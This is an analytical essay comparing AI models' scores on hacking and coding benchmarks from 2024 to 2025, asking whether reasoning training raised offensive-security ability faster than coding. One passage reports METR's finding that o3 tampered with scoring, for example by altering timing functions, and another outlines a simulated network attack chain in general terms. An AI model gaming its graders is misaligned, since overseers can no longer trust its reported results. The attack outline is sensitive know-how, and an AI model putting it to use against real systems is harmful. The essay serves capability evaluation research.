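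OpenAI and Palisade disagree about the starting point. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school tasks in 10 attempts, while Palisade's team took its own results to contradict the view that such models could not do this kind of work. The two sets of tasks differ, so the scores need not match. But measuring a gain from 19% assumes that 19% was about what GPT-4o could do, and the equivalent assumption would have been badly wrong on InterCode-CTF. OpenAI had dropped the high-school tasks as too easy by the time of its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

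Palisade tested o1-preview in the bare scaffold and as a planner in the better one, but did not report a run in which o1-preview did all the work in the better scaffold. ReAct makes an ordinary model reason before it acts, which is part of what reasoning training is supposed to teach. The gains from reasoning training and from the better scaffold might therefore overlap almost completely, or o1-preview might have gained as much from better tools as GPT-4o did.

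## Early 2025: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the non-reasoning GPT-4.5

Palisade's study left it unclear whether reasoning training adds much once an ordinary model has good tools. Early 2025 offers better comparisons because testers ran reasoning and non-reasoning models of similar age on the same tasks. Within about a month, OpenAI published results for two new reasoning models and one very large model without reasoning training. In July, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published results for several pairs of models that differ mainly in whether they reason. Nobody planned these comparisons as controlled experiments, and every pair differs in other ways too.

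### OpenAI's three models

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small and fast reasoning model, on January 31, 2025. Deep research, an agent that browses the web, ran on an early version of o3, the company's next large reasoning model. The *GPT-4.5 system card* reports that GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest language model and that the company scaled its pre-training further than for GPT-4o. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3-mini or deep research is therefore roughly a comparison of more pre-training with reasoning training.

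The scores below come from that card, OpenAI's *Deep research system card* and the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI mostly reused the CTF tasks it had used for o1, repairing or updating fewer than 10% of them. A CTF score is again the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in 12 attempts, while a SWE-bench score is based on single attempts.

| Model | High-school CTF | Collegiate CTF | Professional CTF | SWE-bench Verified |
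|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 53% | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% | 39% with Agentless, 61% with tools |
| Deep research, browsing off | 82% | 55% | 47% | 68% |
| Deep research, browsing on | 92% | 91% | 70% | 68% |

GPT-4.5 falls furthest behind on the professional CTF tasks, as the next table shows. Each cell gives the reasoning model's lead over GPT-4.5, first in percentage points and then in log-odds.

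| Test | o3-mini's lead | Deep research's lead, browsing off |
|---|---|---|
| High-school CTF | 8 (0.33) | 29 (1.40) |
| Collegiate CTF | 5 (0.33) | 39 (1.86) |
| Professional CTF | 19 (2.57) | 45 (3.77) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 (0.04) with Agentless, 23 (0.94) with tools | 30 (1.24) |

o3-mini solved about ten times as many professional tasks as GPT-4.5, despite being a small model. Rounding doesn't change the result: if GPT-4.5's true score was anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, o3-mini's lead was between 2.3 and 2.9 in log-odds.

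How far GPT-4.5 trails o3-mini on coding is less certain, because OpenAI did not name the scaffold it used for GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. The two models tied if OpenAI used Agentless, but GPT-4.5 was 23 points behind if OpenAI used the internal tools it gave o3-mini. That 23-point gap is larger than the 19-point gap on professional CTF tasks, but in log-odds the CTF gap is larger under either assumption.

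GPT-4.5 beat o1's December scores of 46% on high-school hacking tasks and 13% on collegiate ones. It trailed o1 only on professional tasks, where o1 had scored 13%. GPT-4o had solved 19%, 0% and 1% on the three tiers, with fewer attempts and less tool use allowed. So a bigger pre-trained model could do much better on simple hacking tasks, but its professional score barely improved.

Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the gap on the professional challenges. OpenAI took the challenges from public competitions, so any model's training data could have included solutions. But OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its most knowledgeable model, and if models found flags mainly by recalling solutions, GPT-4.5 should have done well.

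On OpenAI's other coding tests, GPT-4.5's deficit depends on the kind of programming. It scored 79% on the 18 interview coding questions, level with deep research and below o3-mini's 92%. In one part of SWE-Lancer, which uses real freelance jobs, the model has to fix an issue in a full application, and end-to-end tests check the result. GPT-4.5 solved 20% of those tasks, slightly more than o1, and deep research solved about 46%. In log-odds, deep research leads GPT-4.5 by 1.2 on these tasks, almost exactly its lead on SWE-bench Verified, a quite different test of software repair. Its lead on professional CTF tasks is about three times as large.

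### Which scores could reflect published solutions

When deep research had browsing on, it could look up solutions to the tasks it was supposed to solve. CTF competitors often publish "writeups" that explain how they found a flag. OpenAI found many attempts in which the model had read crucial steps, or the flag itself, in a writeup of the same challenge.

OpenAI then removed those attempts and recalculated the share of single attempts that succeeded. The high-school score fell from 62.9% to 59.1%, the collegiate score from 56.8% to 39% and the professional score from 29.6% to 17.7%. The recalculated scores were within the margin of error of the scores without browsing. OpenAI concluded that browsing had raised the CTF scores mainly through contamination. The 92%, 91% and 70% in the table are poor measures of hacking ability, so the browsing-off row is the right one to compare with other models.

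Deep research scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified both with and without browsing. Published fixes that the model saw in training could still have inflated the score, because turning off the browser doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

The filtered scores also help with a problem in the first table, which compares hacking scores from 12 attempts with coding scores from one. Deep research solved about 18% of professional tasks per attempt but 47% in 12 attempts. OpenAI gave no single-attempt CTF scores for GPT-4.5, but no model can do better in one attempt than in 12, so GPT-4.5's single-attempt score on professional tasks was at most about 2%. With one attempt each, deep research would lead GPT-4.5 on these tasks by at least 2.1 in log-odds, even after allowing for rounding, compared with 1.24 on SWE-bench Verified.

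This is the firmest evidence from OpenAI's cards that the hacking gap was larger than the coding gap, but it applies only to the professional tier. On the high-school tier, the same argument shows only that the lead was at least about 0.2, which is too low a bound to be useful. Deep research also differs from GPT-4.5 in more than its reasoning. OpenAI had optimised it for browsing, which, like working at a terminal, involves issuing a request, reading the result and deciding what to try next.

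### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pre-trained network as V3, its general-purpose model. Comparing the two therefore avoids the biggest difference between GPT-4.5 and o3-mini, which is in their pre-trained networks. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes *Cybench* results for V3-0324 and R1-0528, the March and May 2025 versions of these models.

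The laboratory ran both in the same scaffold, a ReAct agent from Inspect, the UK AI security institute's publicly released evaluation framework. The agent worked in Kali Linux with a shell and Python. It ran once on each of the 40 tasks and could submit up to three flags. A run ended after 30 messages, which allowed about 15 actions. The agent also had unrestricted internet access, so every model tested could have looked up published solutions.

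V3-0324 solved 10% of the tasks (4 flags) and R1-0528 solved 25% (10 flags), the highest score of any model in the study. The log-odds gain is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.64, so the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The scores in the laboratory's table add up to 90 flags across all models, matching the total in the researchers' discussion of the runs.

V3-0324 and R1-0528 barely differed on some tests of security knowledge. On SecEval, a set of more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions, they scored 74.2% and 73.0%. On SecBench, a larger set, they scored 90.9% and 91.0%. R1-0528 did better on two other question sets, but by a much smaller margin than on *Cybench*. Shanghai AI Lab took a similar pattern in other models as a sign that reasoning helps a model apply its knowledge rather than adding to it.

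The coding gains were smaller. Shanghai AI Lab did not run SWE-bench, so the best comparisons are LiveCodeBench, which uses recent programming-contest problems, and BigCodeBench, which tests whether a model can write functions that use common software libraries correctly. R1-0528 led by 4 points on LiveCodeBench (83.8% to 79.8%, or 0.27 in log-odds) and by 1 point on BigCodeBench (35.1% to 34.1%, or 0.04). These small gains are consistent with DeepSeek's account of the original R1, which had improved only modestly on software engineering.

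At face value, this pair suggests that reasoning training helped hacking much more than coding, but V3-0324 is not a clean control. DeepSeek released it two months after the original R1 and probably applied some of what it had learned from training that reasoning model. Shanghai AI Lab lists better reasoning, code generation and function calling (writing requests in the format that tools accept) among V3-0324's improvements over the first V3.

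The scores on AIME 2024, the mathematics exam that DeepSeek used to track its training, support this suspicion. V3-0324 scored 53.3% in the Shanghai tests, well above GPT-4o's 20% and more than halfway from the base model's 15.6% to DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 77.9%. It also scored 79.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with GPT-4o's 51.0%. If V3-0324 already had much of the benefit of reasoning training on contest problems, R1-0528 had little room to improve on them.

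V3-0324 had no such head start on *Cybench*, where it solved fewer tasks than GPT-4o (17.5%). Comparing the two DeepSeek models therefore probably understates what reasoning training did for contest programming and overstates the difference between hacking and coding.

The difference in dates also affects the hacking results. R1-0528 came two months after V3-0324, and Shanghai AI Lab credits it with better function calling as well as deeper reasoning, so some of the six extra flags may come from cleaner tool calls. Comparing the original V3 with the original R1 in the same scaffold would avoid both problems, but the lab tested only the later versions.

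### The other Shanghai pairs

The same study includes four more pairs. QwQ-32b is a reasoning model that the Chinese company Alibaba built on Qwen-2.5, its earlier general-purpose model. Alibaba's Qwen-3 models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet are hybrids, which can either think at length before answering or reply directly. The table shows the score without reasoning, then the score with it, and the log-odds gain in brackets.

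| Pair | *Cybench* | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, R1-0528 | 10.0%, 25.0% (1.10) | 79.8%, 83.8% (0.27) | 34.1%, 35.1% (0.04) |
| Qwen-2.5-32b, QwQ-32b | 2.5%, 10.0% (1.47) | 53.8%, 90.0% (2.04) | 24.6%, 29.0% (0.22) |
| Qwen-3-8b, thinking off and on | 0%, 5.0% (undefined) | 51.9%, 86.8% (1.81) | 25.0%, 16.2% (−0.54) |
| Qwen-3-32b, thinking off and on | 5.0%, 17.5% (1.39) | 63.7%, 90.8% (1.73) | 28.4%, 27.7% (−0.03) |
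| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 20.0%, 22.5% (0.15) | 63.2%, 87.1% (1.37) | 31.8%, 29.7% (−0.10) |

All five pairs improved on *Cybench*, by between one and six flags each, and the total rose from 15 flags to 32 out of a possible 200. No single gain is strong evidence, but together they are more convincing. If the attempts are treated as independent, the log-odds gain is 0.85 with a standard error of 0.33. The real uncertainty is larger because every pair faced the same 40 tasks.

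The gain on hacking tasks again falls between the gains on two kinds of coding. The average gain on LiveCodeBench was 1.44, while BigCodeBench scores hardly changed on average and fell for three of the five pairs. In autumn 2024, gains seemed to depend on whether a task fit in a prompt or needed many tool calls. BigCodeBench doesn't fit that pattern, because the model answers each question in a single response. Its questions depend more on knowing a library and following a detailed description than on working out an algorithm, and longer thinking seems to help little with either of the first two.

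DeepSeek is the only one of the five pairs in which hacking clearly gained more than contest programming. In the other four, contest programming gained more wherever the log-odds allow a comparison. This pattern fits the view that V3-0324 was an unusually well-prepared control. These results don't show how hacking compares with fixing GitHub issues, because LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench both ask for short, self-contained programs.

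Shanghai AI Lab concluded that reasoning improves CTF performance, citing the three Qwen pairs. It did not discuss the Claude pair, which supports the claim least. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the study with new models and reported a strong correlation between general reasoning ability and success on *Cybench*. This correlation is weaker evidence than the pairs, because models that reason better also tend to be newer, bigger and better at using tools.

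### Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off

Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows the cleanest comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning modes in one respect, because both modes use the same weights. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes it as a hybrid reasoning model. In "extended thinking" mode, it writes out its reasoning before answering, and users can set how many tokens it may use.

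But switching off extended thinking doesn't undo the training behind it. Anthropic used reinforcement learning to teach Claude to think at length, according to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a LessWrong post that quotes the company's documents. Any planning or debugging habits the model learned this way may remain when it answers directly. The comparison therefore measures how much thinking time helps a model that already has reasoning training, as do the two Qwen-3 pairs.

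Extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on *Cybench* only from eight flags to nine, a log-odds gain of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.55. But it raised the model's score from 63.2% to 87.1% on LiveCodeBench and from 30% to 60% on AIME 2024.

A likely reason is that a ReAct agent writes out its thoughts between actions anyway, while a model solving a contest problem in direct mode has to do all its thinking in one answer. This doesn't explain why Qwen-3-32b went from two flags to seven in the same loop. Perhaps Claude already wrote useful plans in direct mode and the smaller Qwen model did not. With one run per task, chance is also a reasonable explanation.

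Anthropic advertised the model mainly for programming. In its release announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, the company claimed the best results of any model on SWE-bench Verified. It reported 63.7% for a single attempt with a minimal scaffold and 70.3% with more computation. To get the higher score, Anthropic generated many candidate fixes, discarded those that failed the tests visible to the model, and used a scoring method to choose among the rest.

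Both headline scores appear to come from the model without extended thinking. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic added its many-samples method "on top of extended thinking mode" for science questions and AIME, but the post does not mention thinking for SWE-bench. Anthropic named mathematics and science as the areas where extended thinking notably improved performance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% without using its long chain of thought, slightly above o3-mini with tools and not far below deep research. The scaffolds differ, and Claude had still had reasoning training, but the result shows that a top score on GitHub issues in early 2025 did not require long thinking before each action. Because Claude was not thinking at length, the 63.7% also can't be used as the "thinking" score in a coding comparison alongside its 22.5% on *Cybench*.

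### Reasoning models that could not work their tools

o3-mini shows how much poor tool use could hide. OpenAI gave it a private coding test in which a model must reproduce code changes that the company's own engineers had made. o3-mini scored 0%, the lowest of any model tested. It kept trying to call a command-line tool that did not exist, when the scaffold offered only Python, and it went on doing so after repeated examples and error messages. OpenAI suspected that these mistakes explained much of the score, along with the long, cluttered conversations they produced.

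On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini scored 39% with Agentless and 61% with tools for editing files and debugging. OpenAI ran the tools test on a slightly different version of o3-mini, but that is unlikely to explain 22 points. In log-odds the difference is 0.89, nearly three times the 0.31 between o3-mini with tools and deep research. An analyst who compared GPT-4.5's 38% with only the lower o3-mini score could conclude that reasoning training did nothing for software repair, while one who used only the higher score could conclude that it helped a great deal.

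If o3-mini made the same kind of mistakes in the open-ended CTF loop, its 21% on professional tasks is an underestimate, and the true gap between it and GPT-4.5 is even wider. Deep research, which was trained to browse, beat o3-mini by 1.1 log-odds on high-school CTF tasks, 1.5 on collegiate tasks and 1.2 on professional tasks, compared with 0.31 on SWE-bench Verified. Its larger underlying model must account for some of the CTF lead, but should have helped with GitHub issues too.

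The Shanghai laboratory also ran GAIA, a tool-based test of general assistants, and reasoning did not reliably improve scores. QwQ-32b scored 8.5%, below the 13.3% of the non-reasoning Qwen-2.5 model of the same size, and turning on thinking lowered Qwen-3-32b's score from 33.9% to 26.1%. Claude's score rose slightly, from 56.4% to 60.0%. The only large gain was DeepSeek's, from 20.0% to 50.3% with R1-0528, the version with improved function calling.

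Despite poor tool use, QwQ-32b and Qwen-3-32b did better with reasoning on the hacking tasks in *Cybench*, although they did worse with it on GAIA. The CTF agent had only a shell, Python and a command for submitting flags, which may have been easier to handle than GAIA's web pages and mixed file types.

Reasoning models showed little sign in these runs of having learned to recover from failure, the skill OpenAI had called a bottleneck for offensive security. Models captured 90 flags in the Shanghai tests, 83 of them on the first submission, and a model that submitted a wrong flag rarely found the right one afterwards. Shanghai AI Lab read this as a lack of self-correction. Submissions are a crude measure, since a model may abandon several bad ideas before it submits anything. But R1-0528 and o4-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model, often used up all their messages on the harder tasks without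 finding a way in. Most of the captured flags came from tasks the fastest human team had solved in under 11 minutes.

Skill at contest programming was a poor guide to how many flags a model would capture. QwQ-32b solved 90% of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 63.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and 51.0% for GPT-4o. On *Cybench*, QwQ-32b captured four flags, Claude eight and GPT-4o seven. QwQ-32b is a fairly small model, so size may explain part of the difference, but it also did much worse than the other two on GAIA's tool-based tasks.

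## Spring and summer 2025: o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 combine reasoning with tools

Several reasoning models of early 2025 lost points because they used their tools badly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. On April 16, OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini, which it had trained to reason and use tools together. Anthropic's Claude 4 models followed in May. In OpenAI's tests, hacking scores rose much more than scores on GitHub issues. However, better tool use probably explains a good part of the rise in hacking scores, and scores on a private coding test that also required tool use rose even more steeply.

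### Tools within the chain of thought

According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), o1 did not support tools for running code or editing files. It thought, gave an answer, and left other software to act on it. o3 and o4-mini can call a tool partway through their reasoning:

1. The model reasons until it has a guess it can test.
2. It writes a request, such as a shell command or a short Python program.
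3. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the output to the text the model is working from.
4. The model carries on reasoning with the result in view, and either builds on the guess or abandons it.

OpenAI (2025) wrote in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* that it used reinforcement learning to teach the models how to use tools and to reason about when to use them. It did not publish its training method, but the one behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero extends naturally to tools. Each attempt then includes the model's thoughts, its commands and their outputs, and a successful attempt reinforces the commands along with the thoughts. Malformed commands tend to ruin an attempt, so the model should learn to avoid them.

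Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a similar change. Google put more computing power into reinforcement learning and trained its models on tasks that require several actions and tool use. The rewards came from both automatic checks and other models, whereas DeepSeek had avoided model-based rewards for its reasoning tasks.

Testing guesses should help with both kinds of task. In the MOTP challenge, a model can test a guess about PHP's loose comparison with one line of code before building an attack on it. In the sympy task, it can run the crashing example, edit the code and run the example again, which o1 couldn't do under Agentless.

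The ability to notice and retry failed steps should help more on longer tasks. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, a five-step task succeeds about 8% of the time. If the model can notice each failed step and retry it once, each step succeeds 84% of the time and the whole task about 42%. The same ability raises success on a two-step repair from 36% to 71%. The gain in log-odds is 2.1 for the five-step task and 1.4 for the two-step repair. But this assumes that the model can tell which step failed, which is hard when a server rejects every bad request in the same way.

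Besides changing tool use, OpenAI increased both training compute and thinking time roughly tenfold, so a comparison of o1 with o3 measures the combined effect of all these changes.

### Hacking gained more than SWE-bench

OpenAI (2025) reported the new CTF scores in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. All CTF scores below are pass@12 and come from tests without web browsing.

| Test | o1 | o3-mini | o3 | o4-mini |
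|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school CTF | 46% | 61% | 89% | 80% |
| Collegiate CTF | 13% | 21% | 68% | 55% |
| Professional CTF | 13% | 21% | 59% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 40.9% | 61% with tools | 69.1% | 68.1% |

The last two SWE-bench scores are OpenAI's figures as listed by Google. The 71% that OpenAI highlighted in the system card was for a version of o3 that it had trained to comply even with unsafe requests. Fortune (2025) noted on launch day that nobody had yet independently verified OpenAI's benchmark results.

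The next table gives each gain in percentage points, with the log-odds gain in brackets.

| Test | o1 to o3 | o3-mini to o3 | o3-mini to o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school CTF | 43 (2.25) | 28 (1.64) | 19 (0.94) |
| Collegiate CTF | 55 (2.65) | 47 (2.08) | 34 (1.53) |
| Professional CTF | 46 (2.26) | 38 (1.69) | 20 (0.96) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 28.2 (1.17) | 8.1 (0.36) | 7.1 (0.31) |

CTF scores rose more than SWE-bench scores in every column, by both measures. From o1 to o3, the CTF gains in log-odds were about twice the SWE-bench gain. From o3-mini to o4-mini, they were three to five times the SWE-bench gain.

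The o1 baseline for coding is uncertain. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 40.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but eight weeks later OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* listed it at 48% with the same scaffold, without explaining the difference. Starting from 48%, the gain to o3 is 21.1 points, or 0.88 in log-odds.

### What else changed between the tests

OpenAI altered several details between its December and April cards:

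- **CTF tasks.** OpenAI repaired or updated fewer than 10% of the challenges between o1 and o3-mini. In December, it had waived its requirement for non-trivial exploitation on the high-school tier. In April, it applied the requirement to most of that tier, so the high-school tasks may have become harder.
- **CTF attempts.** OpenAI gave o1 and o3-mini 12 attempts per task. It ran o3 and o4-mini 16 times and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts."
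- **Length of a CTF attempt.** o1 and o3-mini had up to 60 rounds of tool use. OpenAI stated no limit for o3 and o4-mini.
- **Coding scaffold.** OpenAI tested o1 with Agentless and the three later models with its own tools for editing and debugging. It ran the three later models on a fixed subset of 477 tasks, while its o1 card describes the full set of 500.
- **Coding context.** o3 and o4-mini could work with up to 256,000 tokens of text. OpenAI estimated that this raised o4-mini's score by about 3% and o3's by less than 1%.
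- **Model version.** The o3-mini that scored 61% on SWE-bench was slightly different from the one OpenAI launched.

OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether it applied the standard pass@12 estimate to the CTF runs or chose the best 12 of 16, which would make the score pass@16. If each task has a fixed chance of success per attempt, the four extra attempts can add at most about 10.5 points to the expected score, and only if that chance is about 7% for every task. Even with 10.5 points taken off its professional CTF score, o4-mini gains 0.50 over o3-mini, compared with 0.31 on SWE-bench.

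Longer attempts could matter more. OpenAI credited the higher CTF scores to "improved tool use and ability to make use of long rollouts" (a rollout is one complete attempt). If OpenAI allowed more than 60 rounds, some of the gain came from the extra rounds.

The change of coding scaffold between o1 and o3 favours coding in the comparison with hacking. Moving from Agentless to tools had raised o3-mini's SWE-bench score by 0.89 in log-odds. A similar boost would account for most of the 1.17 gain from o1 to o3, or all of the gain if o1's true baseline was 48%. A fairer coding baseline would therefore probably widen hacking's lead.

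That makes o3-mini and o4-mini the fairest pair in the table, because both are small models and both had tools for the coding test. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, so comparing it with the final o3 is also fairly close. The final o3 beat deep research's scores without browsing by about 0.5 in log-odds on each CTF tier but by only 0.05 on SWE-bench. However, the CTF gains are only 7 to 13 points, and the extra runs could explain nearly all of them.

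### A coding test that gained even more

Besides SWE-bench, OpenAI used a private coding test that asks models to reproduce code changes made by the company's own engineers. Models work with command-line tools and Python, and a hidden unit test grades the result. On this test, o3-mini had scored 0%.

o4-mini scored 39% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI had also corrected some faulty grading on this test, which it thought might be worth 1 to 5 points to older models. Even if o3-mini's true score was 5%, o4-mini's gain was 2.5 in log-odds, compared with 1.53 on the CTF tier where it improved most.

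The same two models therefore differ by 0.31 on one coding test and by at least 2.5 on another. OpenAI suspected that o3-mini failed on the private test because it was weak at following instructions and using tools, and wrote that the newer models had improved at both. On SWE-bench, o3-mini could already use the tools OpenAI gave it, so there was much less to fix. The CTF loop probably falls in between, as o3-mini could solve some of its tasks but may have wasted many commands on others. The apparent difference between hacking and coding may largely reflect how badly o3-mini had coped with each test's tools.

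Better tool use did not raise every coding score. PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and grades thousands of small parts of the work. o4-mini scored 24%, one point above o1, and o3 scored only 18%. In one part of SWE-Lancer, the freelance-work benchmark, the model chooses the best of several proposed fixes. o1 still earned the most on those tasks, $137,125, while o4-mini earned at most $14,250, often because it misidentified the cause of the bug. OpenAI revised SWE-Lancer that July to fix problems that affected these earnings, so the dollar figures are rough.

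Tools also gave the models new ways to cheat. METR tested early versions of both models and found that o3 tried to game the scoring in about 1% of its attempts. On one task, to make a piece of code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the functions that measured the time. METR counted these runs as failures, but a grader who missed the tampering would have counted them as successes.

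### Attacks on a whole network

CTF scores might have risen without the models becoming able to carry out a complete attack. OpenAI tested this with a new evaluation called the cyber range, which places the model inside a simulated network and gives it a goal. The larger of its two scenarios imitates a small online retailer. Starting from one Linux machine, the model has to:

1. find the server that the shop uses to build and deploy its software, which has no password protection, and take the web administrator's login details from it;
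2. log in to the online shop's control panel;
3. exploit a publicly documented flaw to upload a web shell, a script that lets an attacker run commands on the web server; and
4. use the server's cloud credentials to steal customer data.

None of these steps is new to attackers. The task is hard because the model has to find the weaknesses itself and put the steps in the right order.

OpenAI ran each model 30 times under each of three conditions: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan, and with partial code for the solution. No model completed the attack in 12 attempts with the goal alone or with the plan. With the partial code, o3 and o4-mini completed it fairly reliably, while earlier models struggled and did not always read the code properly.

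The second scenario has only two machines. Again, no model succeeded unaided or with hints, although o4-mini, working unaided, reached the final step, which required exploiting a flaw to gain full control of the second machine. With the partial code, o1 and o3-mini could complete this attack too.

No model, old or new, succeeded unaided, even though scores on collegiate CTF tasks had risen from 13% to 68%. With a plan, o3 and o4-mini got much further through the retailer's network, up to the point where they had to get their own code running on the web server. OpenAI attributed their progress to staying focused on the goal and correctly typing complicated commands through the encrypted connection into the network. These are mostly gains in handling tools. The models still could not find and exploit an unfamiliar weakness without the solution code.

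OpenAI also published results from Pattern Labs, a security company that tested the models on 36 challenges of its own.

| Difficulty | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Medium | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Hard | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The two models solved 23 challenges each. Pattern Labs found o3 better than o3-mini, but OpenAI's account includes no o3-mini scores, so the gain can't be calculated. OpenAI had criticised GPT-4o for sticking with a failing plan. In this test, the model sometimes abandoned a working strategy because it mistook a small setback for a serious failure. Reasoning training may have taught models to change plans before they could judge well when to do so.

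### Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4

Google's report gives coding scores for three generations of Gemini. Google describes the two 1.5 models and 2.0 Flash as answering directly, and the 2.5 models as reasoning before they answer. The 1.5 models also lacked built-in tool support, which Google added with Gemini 2.0.

| Test | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
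| LiveCodeBench | 30.3% | 29.1% | 59.3% | 29.7% | 74.2% |
| Aider Polyglot | 2.8% | 21.3% | 56.7% | 16.9% | 82.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | 9.6% | 21.4% | 48.9% | 22.3% | 59.6% |

Google added tool support and thinking to its Flash models in different generations, which helps separate their effects. The generation that added tool support did not improve on contest programming (LiveCodeBench), but it gained 0.94 in log-odds on SWE-bench Verified and 2.24 on Aider Polyglot, which tests code editing in several programming languages. The generation that added thinking gained 1.27 on LiveCodeBench and a further 1.26 on SWE-bench Verified.

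This fits the idea that contest problems need reasoning, while repository repair also needs competent tool use. But the comparison is far from a controlled experiment, because Google also changed the models' architecture, trained them on more code from repositories, and trained the smaller 2.5 models partly to imitate larger ones.

Gemini gained 1.64 on SWE-bench and 1.92 on LiveCodeBench between 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro, a much longer period than the one between o1 and o3. Google says it collected a varied set of engineering tasks for post-training, and it lists code, but not cybersecurity, among the areas that received targeted improvements.

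Google also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous capabilities, including hacking. It found that some were significantly stronger than in earlier Gemini models, but none reached a Critical Capability Level, the threshold at which Google considers a capability dangerous enough to need extra protection. A model can remain below the threshold after either a small gain or a very large one, so this result doesn't show whether hacking improved as fast as coding.

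In Google's comparison with other companies' models, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5%, the highest single-attempt scores listed. Sonnet 4's score was 9 points, or 0.42 in log-odds, above the 63.7% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in February. With several attempts and a way of choosing among them, Anthropic's best score rose from 70.3% to 80.2%, a gain of 0.54 in log-odds. Google took these figures from the developers and warned that different scaffolds make them hard to compare directly.

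The Claude 4 models led on real repositories but trailed by about 25 points on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench. Sonnet 4 scored 48.9% and Opus 4 51.1%, compared with 75.8% for o4-mini and 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By mid-2025, a single "coding score" would have hidden much of the difference between these models, so the coding test must be specified in any claim that hacking grew faster than coding.

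### Peters's outside rerun

In July 2025, Sean Peters, a software engineer, published *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a self-funded study he described as a rough research note. He tested whether METR's finding about software, that the length of task a model can complete doubles about every seven months, also held for hacking. He used the method of Kwa and colleagues to estimate each model's 50% time horizon.

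Peters combined five sets of tasks.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | writes or completes terminal commands |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | turns a description into a command |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | solves beginners' CTF tasks |
| NYU CTF Bench | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | solves university CTF tasks |
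| *Cybench* | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | solves professional CTF tasks |

Each model had one attempt per task. Peters capped it at 15 tool calls on InterCode-CTF and 25 on the two harder CTF sets.

He found that time horizons for hacking doubled about every five months. The best models of 2025 had horizons of about six minutes, compared with roughly 60 minutes in METR's software study. o4-mini did slightly better than both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

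Peters considered the two growth rates similar, but over a year a five-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 5.3 and a seven-month one by only 3.3. If both figures were exact, hacking would be growing clearly faster from a much lower level, but neither is exact, and Peters's is the less certain.

The human completion times are the weakest part of the study. Only *Cybench* has recorded times, and Peters estimated most of the others with help from an AI model. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the recorded times come from the fastest team, which doesn't represent a typical expert well. Peters agreed that this could explain much of the gap between six minutes and 60, because he had also used those times to guide his estimates for the other CTF sets.

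Multiplying every human time by the same factor would lengthen every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. However, the factor would apply mainly to the CTF tasks, so it would not change the oldest models' horizons, which depend on the terminal commands that Peters timed separately. If CTF tasks take a typical expert five times as long as the times used, the newest models' horizons grow by up to a factor of five and the doubling time falls from five months to a little over four.

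The early end of the trend is also weak because Peters gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 zero on all CTF tasks without running them, though this is a reasonable assumption for models that old. Extrapolating back from a six-minute horizon in June 2025 with a five-month doubling time gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a thirtieth of a second in 2019, shorter than any task in the collection. The slope therefore depends partly on extrapolation and partly on typing short commands, which hardly counts as hacking.

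o4-mini's narrow lead is even less secure. OpenAI had found o3 well ahead on professional CTF tasks, 59% to 41%, and METR's software horizons were about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Peters found no obvious errors in his logs and thought chance the likeliest explanation, since with one attempt per task a few lucky successes can change the order. The cap on tool calls may also have held o3 back more, if it makes better use of long attempts. There is a further problem with the grading. o4-mini judged whether answers were correct on the two sets of terminal commands, so it marked its own work on 362 of the 552 tasks.

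Another explanation, from a commenter on LessWrong, is that reinforcement learning is cheaper and faster on small models, so developers can do more of it. o4-mini's result would then be evidence that reasoning training can improve hacking ability, but its lead is too small to support this argument.

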